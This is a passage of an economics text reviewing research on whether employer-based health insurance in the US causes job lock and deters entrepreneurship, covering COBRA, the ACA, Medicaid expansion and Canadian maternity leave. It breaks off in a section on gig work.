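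## American health insurance tied to a job

Unemployment benefits replace part of a lost wage, but Americans who leave a job may also lose their health insurance. *Is employer-based health insurance a barrier to entrepreneurship?* (Fairlie, Kapur and Gates, 2011) reports that nearly two thirds of adults under 65 had insurance through an employer in the mid-2000s. Economists have studied how much the fear of losing this insurance keeps people in jobs they would otherwise leave (job lock), and whether it stops some from starting a business (entrepreneurship lock).

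### Why leaving is expensive

An employer's plan spreads medical costs across its whole workforce, and workers pay no tax on the employer's contribution. People who leave to work for themselves may have to buy a policy on their own. Before the Affordable Care Act of 2010 took full effect, insurers in much of the country could charge sick applicants more, refuse to cover existing illnesses or turn people away. In 2009 the average individual policy for one person cost $2,985 a year, or $5,755 for people aged 60 to 64, not counting policies that people turned down as too expensive.

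Moving to another employer could also be risky. *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (Madrian 1993) cites a survey in which 57 percent of employers excluded existing medical conditions from their plans, typically for six months to two years. Many small firms offered no plan.

Job lock arises because wages do not adjust to each worker's medical costs. Suppose an employer spends $6,000 a year per worker on insurance, and one worker has a child whose treatment costs $20,000 a year. The employer pays this worker the same wage as a colleague with a healthy family, so the worker gets $14,000 a year more in care than the employer spends on the plan. A business that earned $5,000 a year more than the job would not make up for losing the plan, but the same worker might leave to start it if the child were healthy.

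### Job lock among employees

Workers with health insurance from their employer change jobs much less often than workers without it, but this is weak evidence of job lock because jobs that include insurance also tend to have better pensions, holidays and pay. Madrian therefore looked at whether insurance holds back the people who need it most. If job lock exists, a second source of cover should make workers with employer insurance more likely to change jobs, but make little difference to workers without it.

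Madrian tested this on 2,978 married men from a 1987 survey of medical spending. The second source of cover was usually the wife's employer. The table shows the estimated chance that a typical man in the sample would leave his job voluntarily within a year.

| | No insurance from own employer | Insurance from own employer |
|---|---|---|
| No other cover | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Other cover | 24.4% | 11.5% |

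Among men with insurance from their own employer, those with no other coverage were 26 percent less likely to leave their jobs. Among men without insurance from their own employer, having other coverage made almost no difference. Madrian concluded that job lock reduced voluntary departures among insured workers by about 25 percent, though the margin of error is wide.

Two further tests used family size and pregnancy as signs of high medical costs. Among insured men, those with five children were about 45 percent less likely to leave their jobs than those with one. Among uninsured men, the difference was 12 percent. The pregnancy result is weaker. Uninsured men with pregnant wives were about twice as likely to change jobs as other uninsured men, perhaps because they were looking for insurance. When Madrian repeated the pregnancy test with another survey, the estimate had the opposite sign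 but was too imprecise to be informative.

A wife with health insurance usually also has a good job, which could make it easier for her husband to leave his. Madrian's estimates changed little after controlling for the wife's income, and became larger when the sample included only men with working wives. But *Health Insurance Provision and Labor Market Efficiency in the United States* (Holtz-Eakin 1994) found little sign of job lock in a different survey. According to a Levy Institute summary, the spouses' own labour market skills accounted for the extra mobility. Madrian replied that this survey records job changes poorly.

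Later research has not settled the disagreement. Gilleskie and Lutz (2002), in *The Impact of Employer-Provided Health Insurance on Dynamic Employment Transitions*, found no job lock among married men and an effect of 10 to 15 percent among unmarried men. Heim and Lurie note that studies usually find job lock when they compare workers with and without coverage through a spouse, but usually do not when they compare healthy and sick workers. This difference is a reason for doubt, because fear of medical bills should affect the results of both comparisons. The difference may also mean that surveys measure health too crudely.

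### Entrepreneurship lock

A founder has more to lose than someone who changes employers, because a new business has no group plan to join. But the first study of whether this discourages people from starting businesses, *Health Insurance and the Supply of Entrepreneurs* (Holtz-Eakin, Penrod and Rosen, 1994), found no clear effect. It followed American employees from 1984 to 1986. About 2.1 percent of those with an employer's plan became self-employed, compared with 3.3 percent of those without one. In a second survey, the link between insurance and staying in a job was no longer statistically significant after accounting for pensions, dental cover and life insurance. This suggests that part of the gap arises because jobs with health insurance tend to be better in other ways.

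The researchers then looked only at employees with an employer's plan and tested whether a spouse's cover mattered more to those with high expected medical costs. They used twelve measures of those costs, such as days ill in bed and visits to a doctor. Only two measures, both based on medical care in the previous four months, gave a significant result. Even if the result based on nights in hospital was real, giving everyone a second source of cover would have raised the share who became self-employed only from 2.09 to 2.18 percent. Holtz-Eakin and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to expect universal health insurance to increase entrepreneurship much. They suggested that people willing to risk starting a business may not worry much about being uninsured.

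That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Fairlie and colleagues point out that some of the estimates implied that the loss of insurance reduced moves into self-employment by 9 to 15 percent, but were too imprecise to be statistically significant. A 15 percent reduction from a rate of about 2 percent is only 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to detect without a very large sample. Brigitte Madrian and Lars Lefgren later added more years of data from the same survey and found a significant reduction of 25 percent.

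Fairlie and colleagues used a much larger sample from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They matched people's answers from one March to the next and observed about 5,100 moves from a job to business ownership between 1996 and 2006. Each year, 2.9 percent of male employees with insurance from their own employer started a business. The rate was 6.6 percent for men covered through a spouse's employer and 6.5 percent for men with no insurance.

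To compare people in similar jobs, they then limited the sample to employees insured through their own employer. They divided these employees by whether a spouse also had an employer's plan and whether anyone else in the family was in poor health. A sick relative should discourage people from leaving their jobs mainly if they have no second plan.

Among men whose spouse had a plan, those with a sick relative were 0.6 percentage points more likely to start a business than those with a healthy family. Among men whose spouse had no plan, those with a sick relative were 0.7 points less likely to start one. The difference, 1.3 points, is the estimate of entrepreneurship lock. It is large compared with the average rate of 2.9 percent, but it applies only to men with a sick relative. For men with healthy families, the lack of a spouse's plan made a difference of 0.2 points, which is not statistically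 significant. The effect on all insured men would therefore be much smaller than 1.3 points.

The estimate for women is 1.2 points, but the pattern is different. Women with a sick relative were more likely than other women to start a business if their spouse had a plan, and about as likely if their spouse did not. Some may have wanted flexible hours to care for the relative, which only those with a spouse's plan could afford. Insurance would then have given them more control over their work, but they may not have been seeking a risky opportunity. The estimate for women was smaller and no longer significant when the sample was limited to people whose spouses worked full-time.

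A couple might also plan for one of them to take a job with insurance so that the other can start a business. Fairlie and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only insurance that the spouse already had while the other partner was still an employee. This does not help if couples plan more than a year ahead.

### Business ownership at 65

The second test uses a regression discontinuity at age 65 instead of comparing couples. From the month they turn 65, almost all Americans qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, so they no longer need an employer's plan for basic cover.

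The study's survey data gave people's ages in years but not their dates of birth. But the survey interviews each household for four months in a row, so a man recorded as 64 in April and 65 in May must have turned 65 around then. Fairlie and colleagues could thus identify men in the two months before and the two months after the change. They put the month of the change in a separate group because they couldn't be sure of the exact date.

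Among male workers just under 65, 24.6 percent owned a business. The share was 26.6 percent in the month of the change and 28.0 percent just after it. The rise of 3.4 percentage points is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 6.9 points. Ownership hardly changed around most other birthdays from 55 to 75. It showed smaller but statistically significant rises at 59 and 61, which Fairlie and colleagues could not explain and attribute to chance.

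The researchers found no drop in employment or working hours at 65, which suggests that the rise in business ownership did not come from employees retiring and leaving owners as a larger share of the remaining workers. The rise was just as large among full-time workers, so men easing into retirement with a small part-time business do not explain it. When the researchers included men who did not work, ownership rose by 1.3 percentage points from an average of 11 percent, a similar proportional increase that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

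Pensions are also an unlikely explanation. Most Americans first claim Social Security, the public pension, at 62. People can withdraw from the most common workplace savings plan without a penalty from age 59 and a half, and traditional company pensions usually reward staying only until an early retirement age well before 65.

A bigger problem is that the number of new businesses seems too small to explain the jump in ownership. After turning 65, men without a business were only about 0.12 percentage points more likely to start one in a given month, and owners were no less likely to close theirs. Over two or three months, that would raise ownership among all men by about 0.3 points, compared with the 1.3-point jump. Both figures are imprecise, so they may not conflict, but the study gives better evidence that ownership rises at 65 than of the size of the rise. The monthly data also don't cover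 insurance, so the researchers couldn't check whether the men who gained cover were the ones who started businesses.

Even an accurate estimate for men of 65 might not apply to a 35-year-old. Older people have higher medical costs, so Medicare is worth more to them. They have also had decades to build savings and find customers, and about a quarter of the male workers near 65 already owned a business. A 35-year-old is more likely to need insurance for children and to lack the money to start a business.

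Some of the rise may consist of businesses that men would have started at 64 but delayed for a few months until they qualified for Medicare. The jump at 65 could therefore overstate the number of additional businesses that health cover creates among older men. It could also miss younger people who gave up on starting a business because Medicare was decades away.

Medicare provided a separate test in 2006, when it began to cover prescription drugs. Many older workers had previously got this coverage through an employer. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Self-Employment* (Moulton, Diebold and Scott, 2017) used difference-in-differences to compare people aged 65 to 69, who qualified, with people aged 60 to 64, who mostly did not. The drug benefit raised self-employment in the older group by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent. Reduced job lock may not explain the whole increase, because the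 benefit also saved people money and improved their health.

Some workers used the drug benefit to work less. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Does Public Health Insurance Affect How Much People Work?* studied people whose employers offered a retiree health plan only until 65. Before 2006, these people lost their drug coverage if they retired at 65. The new benefit significantly reduced full-time work in this group, mostly because people moved to part-time jobs.

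### The right to keep cover and the means to pay for it

Congress tried to weaken the link between jobs and insurance without replacing employers' plans. A 1985 law known as COBRA lets people who leave a firm with at least 20 workers stay on its health plan, usually for up to 18 months. They must pay up to 102 percent of the full premium, including the part the employer used to pay. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) stopped insurers from imposing waiting periods on new members or excluding their existing conditions if they had been insured continuously, but it did not limit the price of an individual policy.

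HIPAA does not protect people who have a gap in cover, and a founder who leaves a job and can't afford COBRA may have one. By 2009 COBRA cost an average of $1,111 a month for a family. A founder with $20,000 in savings and no income from the business would spend half the savings on insurance in nine months. The worker in the earlier example of job lock could afford to leave even at the full average cost of insurance, but that worker's business had a steady income from the start. The right to buy cover may make no difference to someone with a liquidity constraint.

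Continuation cover was still useful to many people who changed jobs. In *Limited Insurance Portability and Job Mobility*, Gruber and Madrian (1993) studied COBRA and earlier state laws that gave workers similar rights. Minnesota passed the first of these laws in 1974, and more than 20 states followed over the next decade. Because the laws began at different times and lasted for different periods, they could compare changes in mobility across states. Their data covered nearly 30,000 men aged 20 to 54.

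The right to a year of continuation cover raised the share of men who left their job in a given quarter by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 10 percent. Departures rose by 14 percent among men with employer insurance. They also rose by about 3 percent among men without it, who could not benefit from the laws, but that increase is not statistically significant. Subtracting the 3 percent leaves an effect of roughly 10 percent, or about 40 percent of the job lock Madrian had estimated. According to The Incidental Economist's *Job lock*, Gruber and Madrian treated the 10 percent as a lower bound in a later review because continuation cover is so expensive.

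About 19 percent of people who left firms with health insurance bought COBRA cover despite its cost. Most of the others moved to another job with insurance or could join a spouse's plan. Gruber and Madrian estimate that about 65 percent of people without either option bought COBRA. It could be a bargain for people with serious illnesses, because they paid the average price for the firm's workforce.

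Temporary cover suits people between jobs better than founders, who may need insurance for years rather than just until a new employer's plan begins. This could explain why Holtz-Eakin and colleagues found that the state laws had no effect on moves into self-employment. At the time, the laws that applied to their sample provided less than seven months of cover on average. A later study by Madrian and Lefgren also used continuation laws and did find entrepreneurship lock, so the evidence on founders remains mixed.

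HIPAA seems to have done less for mobility. Anna Sanz-de-Galdeano's *Job-Lock and Public Policy* (2006) found no sign that it made insured workers more likely to change jobs. One possible reason is that HIPAA helped people with existing medical conditions but did not require employers to offer a plan. The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *Health Insurance Portability* reports that, among people who had turned down a job change because of health benefits, 33 percent said in 1993 that the new employer offered no health benefits, while 20 percent mentioned an existing condition.

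Workers laid off from a job with health insurance can keep their coverage through COBRA, but they must pay the full premium just as their wages stop. If they can't afford it, they have a strong reason to take the first job that includes insurance, even if they would rather start a business or wait for a better offer.

Congress also gave self-employed people a tax deduction for health insurance, which rose in stages from 25 percent of the premium in 1986 to 100 percent by 2003. Fairlie and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether the deduction increased self-employment. A deduction lowers the cost of insurance only for people who owe tax, and many businesses make little or no profit in their first few years.

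## American reforms that offered health cover outside a job

COBRA let people who left a firm keep its health plan, but only for a limited time and at full price. Four later reforms offered cover that did not depend on the worker's own job. New Jersey opened its individual insurance market to everyone in 1993, Congress created a programme for children in 1997, and Massachusetts aimed for universal cover in 2006. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 extended much of the Massachusetts model to the whole country. If job lock keeps many people from starting a business, self-employment should have risen after each reform. Some studies find that it did and others find no change. The more convincing increases are among people who are older or in poor health.

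### New Jersey's single price

From August 1993, insurers in New Jersey's individual market had to accept every applicant (guaranteed issue) and charge everyone the same price for the same plan, whatever their age or health (pure community rating). A 60-year-old with diabetes could leave a job and buy a plan for the same price as a healthy 25-year-old.

DeCicca (2010) found in *Health Insurance Availability and Entrepreneurship* that self-employment then rose in New Jersey compared with several sets of other states. Heim and Yang (2014) report DeCicca's estimate as an increase of 15 to 25 percent in *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act on Self-Employment*. The increase was larger among people who were unmarried, older or less healthy. Older and less healthy people gain most from a single price, and unmarried people have no spouse's plan to join, so this pattern supports the idea that insurance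 caused the increase.

The result comes from a rule change in one state, so anything else that happened in New Jersey in those years could have affected it. Heim and Yang cite a later study by Bradley Heim and Ithai Lurie of similar rules across the country. It found no significant change in the number of self-employed people, but their average age rose.

A single price could easily have this effect. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are young and cost $2,000 a year to insure, and half are older and cost $6,000. At a single price of $4,000, older customers save $2,000 and young ones pay $2,000 more. Some older employees can afford to start a business, while some young founders go back to a job with insurance. If young customers drop out, the price rises towards $6,000 and the older founders lose their discount.

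New Jersey's scheme did run into this problem. Monheit, Cantor and colleagues (2004), in *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey*, reported that the scheme was keeping its high-risk members and seemed to be heading for collapse. It had become fragile because people had better opportunities to get insurance through a job.

### Cover for children only

The State Children's Health Insurance Program (SCHIP), which began in 1997, covers children in families with moderate incomes. It does not cover their parents, but it gives them one less reason to stay in a job. Gareth Olds studied the programme in a Brown University dissertation, *Entrepreneurship and the Social Safety Net*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Food Stamp Entrepreneurs*, Olds used census data from 1992 to 2011 to compare households just above and just below the income limit, before and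 after the programme began.

Self-employment among eligible families rose 23 percent, from just under 15 percent to over 18 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*. Ownership of incorporated businesses rose from 4.3 to 5.8 percent, so at least some of the extra founders were starting formal businesses rather than doing odd jobs. A later version of the study reports an overall increase of about 15 percent.

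Both estimates are large for a programme that insures only the children. Some families had probably been paying for their children's insurance, so the programme also freed up money they could put into a business. Business owners also have more control over their reported income than employees do, and some may have kept it below the programme's limit to qualify. That would raise the share of business owners among eligible families without creating any new businesses.

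### Massachusetts in 2006

Massachusetts already required insurers to accept all applicants before its 2006 reform, so the reform mainly made insurance cheaper. It expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and subsidized private insurance for people earning up to three times the poverty line. It also merged the individual market, with about 50,000 members, into a small-business market of more than 700,000.

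Other parts of the law could discourage people from starting a business. Almost everyone had to buy insurance, and firms with more than ten full-time employees had to contribute to their workers' cover or pay a penalty of up to $295 a year per worker. More jobs then came with insurance, which gave employees another reason to stay.

The first estimates disagreed about the direction of the effect. Niu (2014), in *Health Insurance and Self-Employment*, used the Current Population Survey and found that the reform raised self-employment by 0.71 percentage points, or 8.4 percent, with a smaller effect in the long run. Heim and Lurie (2014), in *Does health reform affect self-employment?*, used tax returns from 1999 to 2010 and found a decline, which they called "tenuous", in the share of taxpayers who earned most of their income from self-employment. The share rose among older taxpayers but fell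 among single people and those aged 35 to 49.

In *Did the Massachusetts Health Reform Program Increase Self-Employment?*, Chattopadhyay (2020) explains part of the disagreement. When only one state has a reform, the usual formulas understate the margin of error. Chattopadhyay instead repeated the calculation for other states as if each had passed the reform. Massachusetts did not stand out, and Niu's result was no longer statistically significant. A comparison with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match Massachusetts before the reform, also showed no significant effect on total self-employment.

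Chattopadhyay found a rise in incorporated self-employment among people aged 40 or younger, but it faded once the law was fully in force. Salaried workers of the same age lost an average of $6,176 in income, which Chattopadhyay attributes to employers passing on the cost of insurance. If so, lower pay may have led these founders to leave their jobs.

### The Affordable Care Act

Since 2014 the ACA has required insurers across the country to accept every applicant and barred them from charging sick people more. It set up exchanges where people can buy individual policies, with tax credits for those on low and middle incomes. The share of self-employed adults without insurance fell from 29 percent in 2013 to 19.2 percent in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *The Affordable Care Act's Impact on Small Business* (2018).

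In 2013, Linda Blumberg, Sabrina Corlette and Kevin Lucia predicted in a brief for the Urban Institute, a think tank, that the law would add about 1.5 million self-employed people. They applied DeCicca's estimate and the results of Fairlie and colleagues to states without similar rules. Some 15 million Americans were self-employed in 2015, so this would have been an increase of about a tenth.

Heim and Yang tested the prediction by comparing states where the law changed a lot with Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had similar rules. They found no significant difference in self-employment. They also found that employees with access to a spouse's plan were still more likely than others to become self-employed, which suggests that entrepreneurship lock persisted. However, their data end in July 2014, seven months after the new policies began, when the exchanges still had serious early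 problems. A later version, covering the first two years, also found mostly small and insignificant effects.

**Young adults.** Since September 2010, family health plans have had to cover policyholders' children until their 26th birthday. In his 2013 job-market paper, James Bailey estimated that this rule raised self-employment among people aged 19 to 25 by 13 to 24 percent.

The raw figures show little sign of such an increase. Self-employment fell from 2.36 to 2.19 percent in this age group and from 5.49 to 5.27 percent among people aged 27 to 33. The younger group's rate fell by 0.06 percentage points less, but by a larger share of its starting level (7 percent against 4 percent), so the direction of the effect depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in percent. The estimate rose to between 0.32 and 0.58 points only after Bailey added earlier years and adjusted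 for differences between the groups.

Bailey then withdrew the finding. In a revised version of the paper, Bailey called the original estimate "naive" and reported that it failed placebo tests and did not hold when the comparison group was examined more closely. The published version (2017) finds no overall increase in self-employment, but a rise of 19 to 23 percent among disabled young adults. Heim, Lurie and Simon, in *Did the Affordable Care Act Young Adult Provision Affect Labor Market Outcomes?*, also found no significant effect on self-employment in tax records from 2008 to 2013.

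The rule gave young adults cover that did not depend on their own job, but that cover usually depends on a parent's job, which gave parents a new reason to stay in their jobs. Economist Writing Every Day's *Parental Job Lock* reports that Hannah Bae and colleagues found more job lock among parents after the rule took effect.

Bailey and Dhaval Dave compared people in their early sixties, who could benefit from the exchanges, with people in their late sixties, who already had Medicare. The ACA raised self-employment in the younger group by 3 to 4 percent, according to Bailey's *The ACA and Entrepreneurship* in Economist Writing Every Day. This is much smaller than the jump in business ownership at 65 described earlier, possibly because many people have to pay a substantial premium on the exchanges, whereas Medicare is heavily subsidized for everyone.

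Blume-Kohout (2024), in *Entrepreneurship Lock and the Demand for Health Insurance*, studied people aged 30 to 64 who had no access to a spouse's plan or a public programme and had a condition for which insurers could previously have turned them down. Their chance of being self-employed rose by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in 2015 and 2016, but returned to its earlier level in 2017 and 2018. Blume-Kohout links the reversal to doubts about whether the exchanges would survive, but premiums also rose faster after 2016, so cost may have mattered as much.

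The ACA was meant to open Medicaid to all adults with incomes below 138 percent of the poverty line, but in 2012 the Supreme Court made this optional for states. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia expanded Medicaid on 1 January 2014, several more did so later, and others refused. Adults without children gained most, because most states had previously excluded them.

Another paper titled *Health Insurance and the Supply of Entrepreneurs* (Kyung Min Lee, 2020) used the Current Population Survey to compare low-income childless adults in 22 states that expanded Medicaid and 18 that did not. Self-employment rose by 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points more in the expansion states, which is 14 to 22 percent of the average rate of 7.6 percent. Adjusting for differences between the groups lowered the main estimate from 1.1 to 0.8 points.

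Several findings suggest that insurance caused the rise in self-employment. More people became self-employed, while the exit rate hardly changed. Among married people, the effect was larger for those who could not join a spouse's plan. People with incomes too high for Medicaid showed no increase, so a general improvement in these states' economies is a less likely explanation.

But the effect seems too large for the number of people who enrolled. Medicaid enrolment in the sample rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, and Kyung Min Lee estimates that cover made new enrollees about 11 points more likely to be self-employed, which would more than double the usual rate. Some self-employed people may also have reported lower incomes to qualify, and the data show signs of this just below the income limit. Lee reduced this problem by including people with incomes up to three times the poverty line.

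Lee and Winters (2020), in *State Medicaid Expansion and the Self-Employed*, found no significant effect of the expansion on self-employment in the American Community Survey, which covers 1 percent of the population each year. The result was much the same for people below 250 percent of the poverty line. Below 138 percent, incorporated self-employment rose by 0.12 percentage points, but Lee and Winters doubt this result because unincorporated self-employment should have responded more and did not.

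The Medicaid expansion did help people who were already self-employed. Lee and Winters estimate that it raised the share of unincorporated business owners with insurance by 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points among incorporated owners and employees. The gain for unincorporated owners grew from 2 points in the first year to about 6 points four years later. An insurance floor can therefore make it safer to run a small business without leading many more people to start one.

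### Why the results conflict

| Study | Who could benefit | Comparison group | Change in self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, published version | Ages 19 to 25 | People just over 26 | None overall |
| Bailey and Dave | Early sixties | Late sixties | Up 3 to 4 percent |
| Blume-Kohout | People with a health condition and no other cover | People with less need of individual insurance | Up 1.4 to 1.8 points, then back to the earlier level |
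| Heim and Yang | Ages 27 to 60 | States with similar rules already | None |
| Kyung Min Lee | Low-income childless adults | The same group in states that did not expand Medicaid | Up 14 to 22 percent |
| Lee and Winters | Citizens aged 26 to 64 | States that had not expanded Medicaid | None |

Age and health explain much of the disagreement. A healthy 23-year-old has low medical costs and may not worry about going without insurance, which is much riskier for a 62-year-old or someone with a chronic illness. Bailey also notes that the ACA generally lowered individual premiums for older people and raised them for younger ones. The average effect across all adults could therefore be close to zero even if the law allowed some people to leave their jobs.

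The two Medicaid results are harder to reconcile. Lee and Winters's main sample includes many people who earn too much for Medicaid, which would hide an effect on the poor. But they also found almost no effect among people on low incomes. The most important remaining difference is that they included parents, some of whom qualified for Medicaid before 2014. If childless adults made up half of the low-income group, a rise of 1.1 points among them would be 0.55 points across the whole group. With a survey that large, Lee and Winters would probably have detected at least part of such an increase.

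The studies also define self-employment differently. Kyung Min Lee counted people whose longest job in the previous year was self-employment, while the larger American Community Survey records current work. Analyzing childless adults separately in that survey would help settle the question. For now, the safest conclusion is that expanding Medicaid had little effect on total self-employment and may have had some effect on poor adults without children.

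Low statistical power is another reason studies disagree. About 1.4 percent of employees with an employer's plan become self-employed each year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise in that rate, a simple comparison needs about 110,000 people in each of two groups. A difference-in-differences comparison needs about 220,000 in each group before the reform and another 220,000 in each after it. Heim and Yang's comparison of employees had about 257,000 monthly observations in all, many of them from the same people, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

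Low power can also exaggerate positive results. If the true effect is small, a small study will produce a statistically significant estimate only when chance pushes that estimate well above the truth. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. But journals have published null results on the ACA, including those by Bailey, by Heim and Yang, and by Lee and Winters. Unpublished null results are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though nobody can count the studies that researchers abandoned.

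Selective emphasis may be a bigger problem. Lee and Winters's main table of employment results has 20 estimates, and only one was significant, the rise in incorporated self-employment among the poorest group. At the usual 5 percent standard, chance would produce one false positive in 20 on average. Yet the Department of Labor's 2026 review, *State Medicaid Expansion and the Self-Employed*, includes this increase in its highlights and reports the main finding of no effect only further down.

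Later papers can also misreport results. *The Cost of Health Insurance and Entry into Entrepreneurship* (Fossen, Hossain and colleagues, 2021) cites Heim and Lurie's Massachusetts study as evidence that self-employment increased, but that study's main result was a decline.

### The larger tax credits and their end

The ACA's tax credits cap the share of income a household pays for a benchmark plan on the exchange. In 2019 the cap was about 2 percent for people just above the poverty line and nearly 10 percent for people at three to four times the line. The credits partly insure founders against low earnings, because they grow when a founder's income falls. But in states that did not expand Medicaid, most adults below the poverty line get neither Medicaid nor a credit, so founders whose businesses earn almost nothing can lose the credit.

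The original credits also stopped abruptly at four times the poverty line, or $103,000 for a family of four in 2019. Suppose the benchmark plan for such a family costs $18,000 a year. With an income of $100,000, the family pays $9,860 and the credit covers the other $8,140. If the family earns $4,000 more, it loses the entire credit. The cutoff is a particular problem for founders, who often can't predict what their business will earn.

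In 2021 Congress increased the credits and removed this income cut-off, but it let both changes expire at the end of 2025. Some self-employed people lost only part of their credit, but those with incomes above four times the poverty line lost all of it. Within that higher-income group, older people face the largest increases in what they pay for cover, because premiums rise with age. *Mind the Gap*, a report by the advocacy group New Jersey Policy Perspective, estimates the loss to New Jersey residents at $500 million.

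Self-employed people and small-business owners depend heavily on the exchanges. A Treasury study cited by the Commonwealth Fund found that 1.4 million of them bought cover there in 2014, or one in five exchange customers. Congress increased the credits well after that, so the figure does not show how many would have gone uninsured without the increase.

Fossen and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how premiums affect whether people start businesses. They compared how employees with their own employer's plan and people covered through a family member's plan responded when local exchange premiums changed. The second group could keep their cover if they started a business. When the premium rose by $100 a month, the yearly chance of becoming self-employed fell by 0.25 percentage points, or 18 percent, among employees with their own plan relative to the second group. The margin of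 error puts the drop between about 0.02 and 0.47 points.

This estimate is weaker than it looks. Among employees with their own plan, entry fell by only about 0.10 points for each $100. The other 0.15 points came from a rise in entry among people with family cover, whom the premium should not have affected. An earlier version of the research, in Hossain's (2021) thesis *Three Essays on Labor Supply Focusing on Entrepreneurship and Health Insurance*, also found that entry was not sensitive to premiums. The methods may have improved between the thesis and the article, but a result that appears in only one version needs confirmation.

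Fossen and colleagues used their estimate to predict that larger credits, worth $50 a month per person, would raise entry into self-employment by about 9 percent. If losing the credits has the opposite effect, entry among employees with their own plan would fall by a similar proportion. Both forecasts assume that people respond to a change in the credit as they do to a change in the listed premium. Fairlie's latest annual figures on new business owners cover 2025, when the larger credits were still in force, so they can't show the effect of their expiry.

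Comparing people whose incomes were just above and just below four times the poverty line before the credits ended could provide better evidence, because those above the line lost much more help. Researchers would also need to count existing owners who close their business to take a job with insurance, because higher premiums affect them immediately.

Medicaid will also become harder to keep. From 2027, most adults on the programme will have to document 80 hours of work or community service a month, according to New Jersey Policy Perspective. A laid-off worker who spends several months preparing a business may find it harder to prove those hours than an employee with a payslip would.

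## Reserved jobs, gig work and wage insurance

Someone who leaves a job to start a business may go a few months without income. If the business fails, their next job may also pay less than the old one, and the gap can last for years. Unemployment benefits and health cover do little about this long-term loss. Three things can reduce it: a right to return to the old job, flexible work that is easy to pick up, and insurance that tops up the pay of people who accept a lower wage.

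### A year's leave in Canada

Canadian provinces require employers to hold a mother's job open after a birth. Most provinces guaranteed between 18 and 35 weeks for births before 31 December 2000. Mothers who gave birth on or after that date got at least 52 weeks, and federal insurance paid them for up to 50 weeks instead of 25. The payments were 55 percent of their normal pay, up to C$413 a week.

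Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, compared women whose first child was born just before or just after this date. They used the 2006 census to see what work the women were doing five years later. The provinces announced the longer job guarantee in November 2000 at the earliest, when these women were already pregnant. The number of births did not jump at the cutoff, and the mothers on either side were similar in age, education and ethnicity. Other rules may change at the end of a year, so the researchers subtracted any jump at the cutoff among fathers, who rarely took the leave.

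The longer leave raised the share of mothers who earned at least half their income from self-employment by 1.9 percentage points relative to fathers. That is an increase of about 45 percent over the average of 4.2 percent, with a confidence interval of 11 to 80 percent.

The result is probably less certain than that interval suggests. Only one household in five answered the detailed census questions, so the comparison of births within 30 days of the cutoff covers about 4,600 mothers, of whom roughly 200 were mainly self-employed. More than a third of the estimate comes from a drop among fathers that is not statistically significant. Among mothers alone, the rise was about 1.2 points. The reported margin of error also shrinks when the researchers use only births within ten days of the cutoff, even though that leaves only about a third of the sample. This is probably because they calculate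 the margin by grouping births by week, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are few weeks.

Other checks support the finding. No similar jump occurred at the end of other years, and the effect was larger in provinces where the leave increased more.

Quebec already guaranteed 70 weeks of leave, so mothers there gained only the longer payments, which helps to separate the effect of the extra pay from that of the job guarantee. These mothers did not become measurably more likely to work for themselves. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that longer payments alone were not enough to increase self-employment. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge that a job guarantee without some income might not be enough either.

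Many of the additional businesses seem to have been substantial. By 2006 the reform had raised the share of mothers with an incorporated business by 1.6 points and the share with paid employees by 1.5 points. Its effects on unincorporated businesses and on those without employees were smaller and not statistically significant, but the differences between these effects are too uncertain to show that the reform favoured better businesses. Some of the additional businesses had also closed by 2006. In tax records for people who had worked only as employees before the birth, the effect on having any self-employment income peaked at 6.0 points in 2003 and fell to 2.8 points by 2005.

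More than half of the additional founders worked in health care, social assistance or professional services. The effect came mainly from industries where businesses are cheap to start but often fail. It was also larger among women from industries with a large pay penalty for people who left for self-employment and came back, as one would expect if fear of damaging their careers had held them back. Women who remained employees were no more likely to change industry, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that a year away led women to rethink their careers in general. In an earlier version of the research, *Experimenting with Entrepreneurship*, Gottlieb and colleagues report that more educated founders drove the results.

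### The option to abandon a venture

A reserved job gives a founder the option, but not the obligation, to abandon the business and go back to the old salary.

Suppose an employee earns 60 a year and plans to work for ten more years. They could start a business that would earn 20 in its first year. After that, it has a 30 percent chance of earning 90 a year, and otherwise it would keep earning 20. They would know which by the end of the first year. The table shows their expected earnings over the ten years.

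| Choice | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Stay in the job | 600 |
| Start the business and keep it even if it does badly | 389 |
| Start the business and, if it does badly, find a new job paying 50 | 578 |
| Start the business and, if it does badly, return to the old job paying 60 | 641 |

The business is worth trying only with the reserved job, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. This depends on the uncertainty, because a business sure to earn 41 a year, the average of 90 and 20 at these odds, would never be worth trying. A reserved job therefore encourages ventures that might do very well and whose prospects become clear before the leave ends.

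In the model of Gottlieb and colleagues, a longer leave gives people more time to find out how good their idea is. People who would lose little pay by quitting would quit to test the idea anyway. If taking leave harms a career despite the legal protection, those with the most to lose go back early. The length of the leave therefore affects the decisions of people between these extremes.

New mothers may also value the flexible hours of self-employment more than other workers do, so the Canadian effect may differ in size for other groups. Sweden lets employees take up to six months of leave to start a business, and a study of that right would be a more direct test.

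### Gig work as a fallback

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft let approved drivers work whenever they like, so a founder can drive a few evenings when the business has a bad month, or full-time if it fails. Unlike the other protections here, this income is not guaranteed, because it depends on demand and on what the platform pays.

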